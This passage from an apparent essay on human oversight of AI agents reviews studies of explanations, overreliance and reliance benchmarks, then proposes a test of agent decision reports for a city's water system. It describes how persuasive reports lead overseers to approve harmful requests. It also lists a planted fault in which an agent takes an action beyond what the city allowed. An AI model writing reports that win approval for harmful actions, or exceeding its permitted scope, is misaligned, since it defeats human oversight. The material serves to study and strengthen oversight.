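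How well an explanation reveals a fault depends on the kind of fault as well as its size. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people who reviewed an agent's finished work judged it more accurately when shown a diagram of the steps than when shown a chat. The diagram helped most with errors visible in the steps themselves, and less when the agent had mistaken a fictional place for a real European one. Similarly, a list of steps could show the city manager that the pipe study is missing, but not that the agent has misread the pipe records.

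An overseer's confidence is again a poor measure of whether an explanation worked. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. When people saw the usual long list of the agent's steps, they missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then designed a display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

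### Whether decisions improve

In many early studies, people made better decisions with an AI system that explained itself than they did alone, which seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone would usually have done better still. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 75%.

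One study used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Its 1,626 participants judged whether book and beer reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. People working with the AI did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not improve on showing only the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. The harm from accepting more wrong advice, called overreliance, cancelled out most of the gain from accepting more right advice.

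*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made no significant difference.

Combining people with AI worked well when the people were the better judges. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified 81% of birds correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together only 69%. People who are good at a task can probably tell when to overrule the AI. The city manager is a worse judge of water chemistry than the AI, as people were with the hotel reviews.

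Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) later analysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, with more hopeful results. Only ten of the 74 papers included experiments in which participants learned the right answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range includes zero. No experiment varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

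If feedback is the deciding factor, overseers of irreversible decisions are at a disadvantage because they may wait years for it. Testers could provide it sooner by planting faults in practice requests and revealing the right answer immediately after each one.

Feedback should also help people when they later work alone. In Buçinca and colleagues' exercise experiment, the best explanations improved people's later unaided answers but not their answers at the time, so a test that ended before the unaided answers would have missed the benefit. Baer and colleagues, by contrast, describe a study in which incorrect explanations made people worse at recognising architectural styles, even after they stopped using the AI.

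### An ideal user of the same information

A score of +61 is hard to interpret without knowing what was possible. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal user who sees the same information, knows how reliable each part of it is and always makes the best decision. They calculate two reference points:

- The **baseline** is the best result available from a fixed rule, such as always following the AI.
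- The **benchmark** is what the ideal user would achieve by judging each case separately.

The gap between them is the most that anyone could gain from the information. A real person's shortfall from the benchmark consists of reliance loss, which comes from accepting the AI's advice too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from accepting it in the wrong cases.

The same method works for the 100 requests if approving a request counts as accepting advice. Refusing everything gives the baseline score of 0. The benchmark is 90 if the reports contain enough information to identify every harmful request. An overseer who reads persuasive reports approves 98.1 requests on average. An ideal user who had to approve that many would choose all 90 sound requests and 8.1 harmful ones, and score −72. Approving too many requests loses 162 points, and approving the wrong ones loses the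 remaining 18.9.

| Style of report | Points | Lost by approving too many or too few | Lost by approving the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | −34.5 | 30 | 94.5 |
| **More persuasive** | −90.9 | 162 | 18.9 |
| **More informative** | +61 | 8 | 21 |

Readers of persuasive reports need to approve fewer requests, while readers of ordinary reports approve nearly the right number but need help judging which ones to approve. When Guo, Wu and colleagues applied the method to the law school questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, they found that people accepted the AI's answers too often, but that nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which answers to accept.

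Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation is worthless to an ideal user who already sees the AI's answer and everything it was based on, because the explanation is computed from these. It can help real people with the same information only by making up for their limits. The city manager hasn't read the treatment records, so a decision report also gives her new facts. These would be valuable even to an ideal reader who hadn't seen the records, and their value is that of a message as defined earlier.

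The same researchers reanalysed two sets of experiments. For fake hotel reviews, highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by ten percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by seven, so a large part of the benefit may not have come from the explanation's content. For the sentiment of book and beer reviews, explanations changed accuracy by two points at most. The explanations contained almost nothing useful that people hadn't already taken from the reviews. The researchers could have predicted this by testing people without explanations first.

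People often fall far short of the benchmark. In an experiment described in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), the AI's predictions captured about 65% of the value of the available information. People's decisions captured about 15% without the AI and 30% with it.

Calculating a benchmark takes many cases with known answers. It is also difficult for long texts, because each text is unique and the calculation can assume that the ideal user recognises each one. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases together, which makes the benchmark less precise. Nobody can calculate a benchmark for a single decision about a city's water, but a city can use the method to test how an agent writes its reports in general.

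### A test for decision reports

A city could use the test below to find out whether a new style of report is better than its current one. All figures are illustrative.

**Comparison groups.** The tester assigns people at random to one of four groups. All of them see the same requests, accompanied by:

1. no explanation;
2. filler of the same length, which sounds reasonable but doesn't help to tell sound requests from harmful ones;
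3. the current style of report;
4. the new style of report.

The filler guards against the effect of the random highlights. Participants should know as little about the subject as the real overseer does. Their pay should depend on their points, so that a harmful approval costs them 20 times what a sound one earns.

**Planted faults.** Each participant answers ten requests, one of them harmful, in random order. The tester should plant the fault in the agent's information and let the agent write the report itself. For example, if the tester removed the lead pipes from the city's records, the agent would honestly recommend switching without orthophosphate, and its report would read like a real mistake. Other requests should contain a missing step, a forecast based on weak evidence, or an action that goes beyond what the city has allowed. If developers train the agent on the results, the tester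 should keep some kinds of fault secret. A separate group should answer 50 or more requests, because people in Anthropic's experiment missed more dangerous commands as the session went on.

A chemist should also read each harmful request, with the same report and attachments. If the chemist can't find the fault either, the report probably lacks the necessary information. If the chemist finds it and the other participants don't, the report contains the information but doesn't make it clear to them. The chemist is only a rough substitute for the ideal user, since chemists know things that aren't in the report.

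**A question about changed circumstances.** After each decision, participants predict what the agent would recommend if one fact were different. The tester finds the right answer by giving the agent the changed facts. The questions should require more than common sense. Almost anyone could guess that a city without lead pipes doesn't need orthophosphate, but it is harder to predict whether the agent would still recommend orthophosphate if the city doubled its pH treatment. For some questions, the recommendation should stay the same. The group without explanations answers the same questions, to show how much people can guess.

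**Sample size.** Suppose people who read the current reports approve 60% of the harmful requests. With one harmful request per person, an 80% chance of detecting an improvement at the usual standard of statistical significance requires about this many people:

| Harmful approvals fall from 60% to | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14 |
| 40% | 97 |
| 50% | 388 |

Even the smallest of these improvements is worth 20 points per 100 requests. Giving each person more harmful requests would require fewer people, but it would make them more suspicious than a real overseer.

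**What counts as failure.** The tester should write down the conditions before the test begins. The new style fails if any of these is true:

- It scores no better than refusing everything, the current reports or the filler.
- It makes people more confident without improving their score.
- Its readers predict the agent's recommendations no better than people who saw no explanation.
- Most of its readers approve any one kind of planted fault, even if the average score is good.

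A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two styles are equally good. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, predictions were 6.6 percentage points less accurate with the 85% bands than with perfect ones, but the data were consistent with no difference and with one of more than ten points. If the city gets a result like this, it should keep its current reports and test more people. A high approval rate should not count in the new style's favour.
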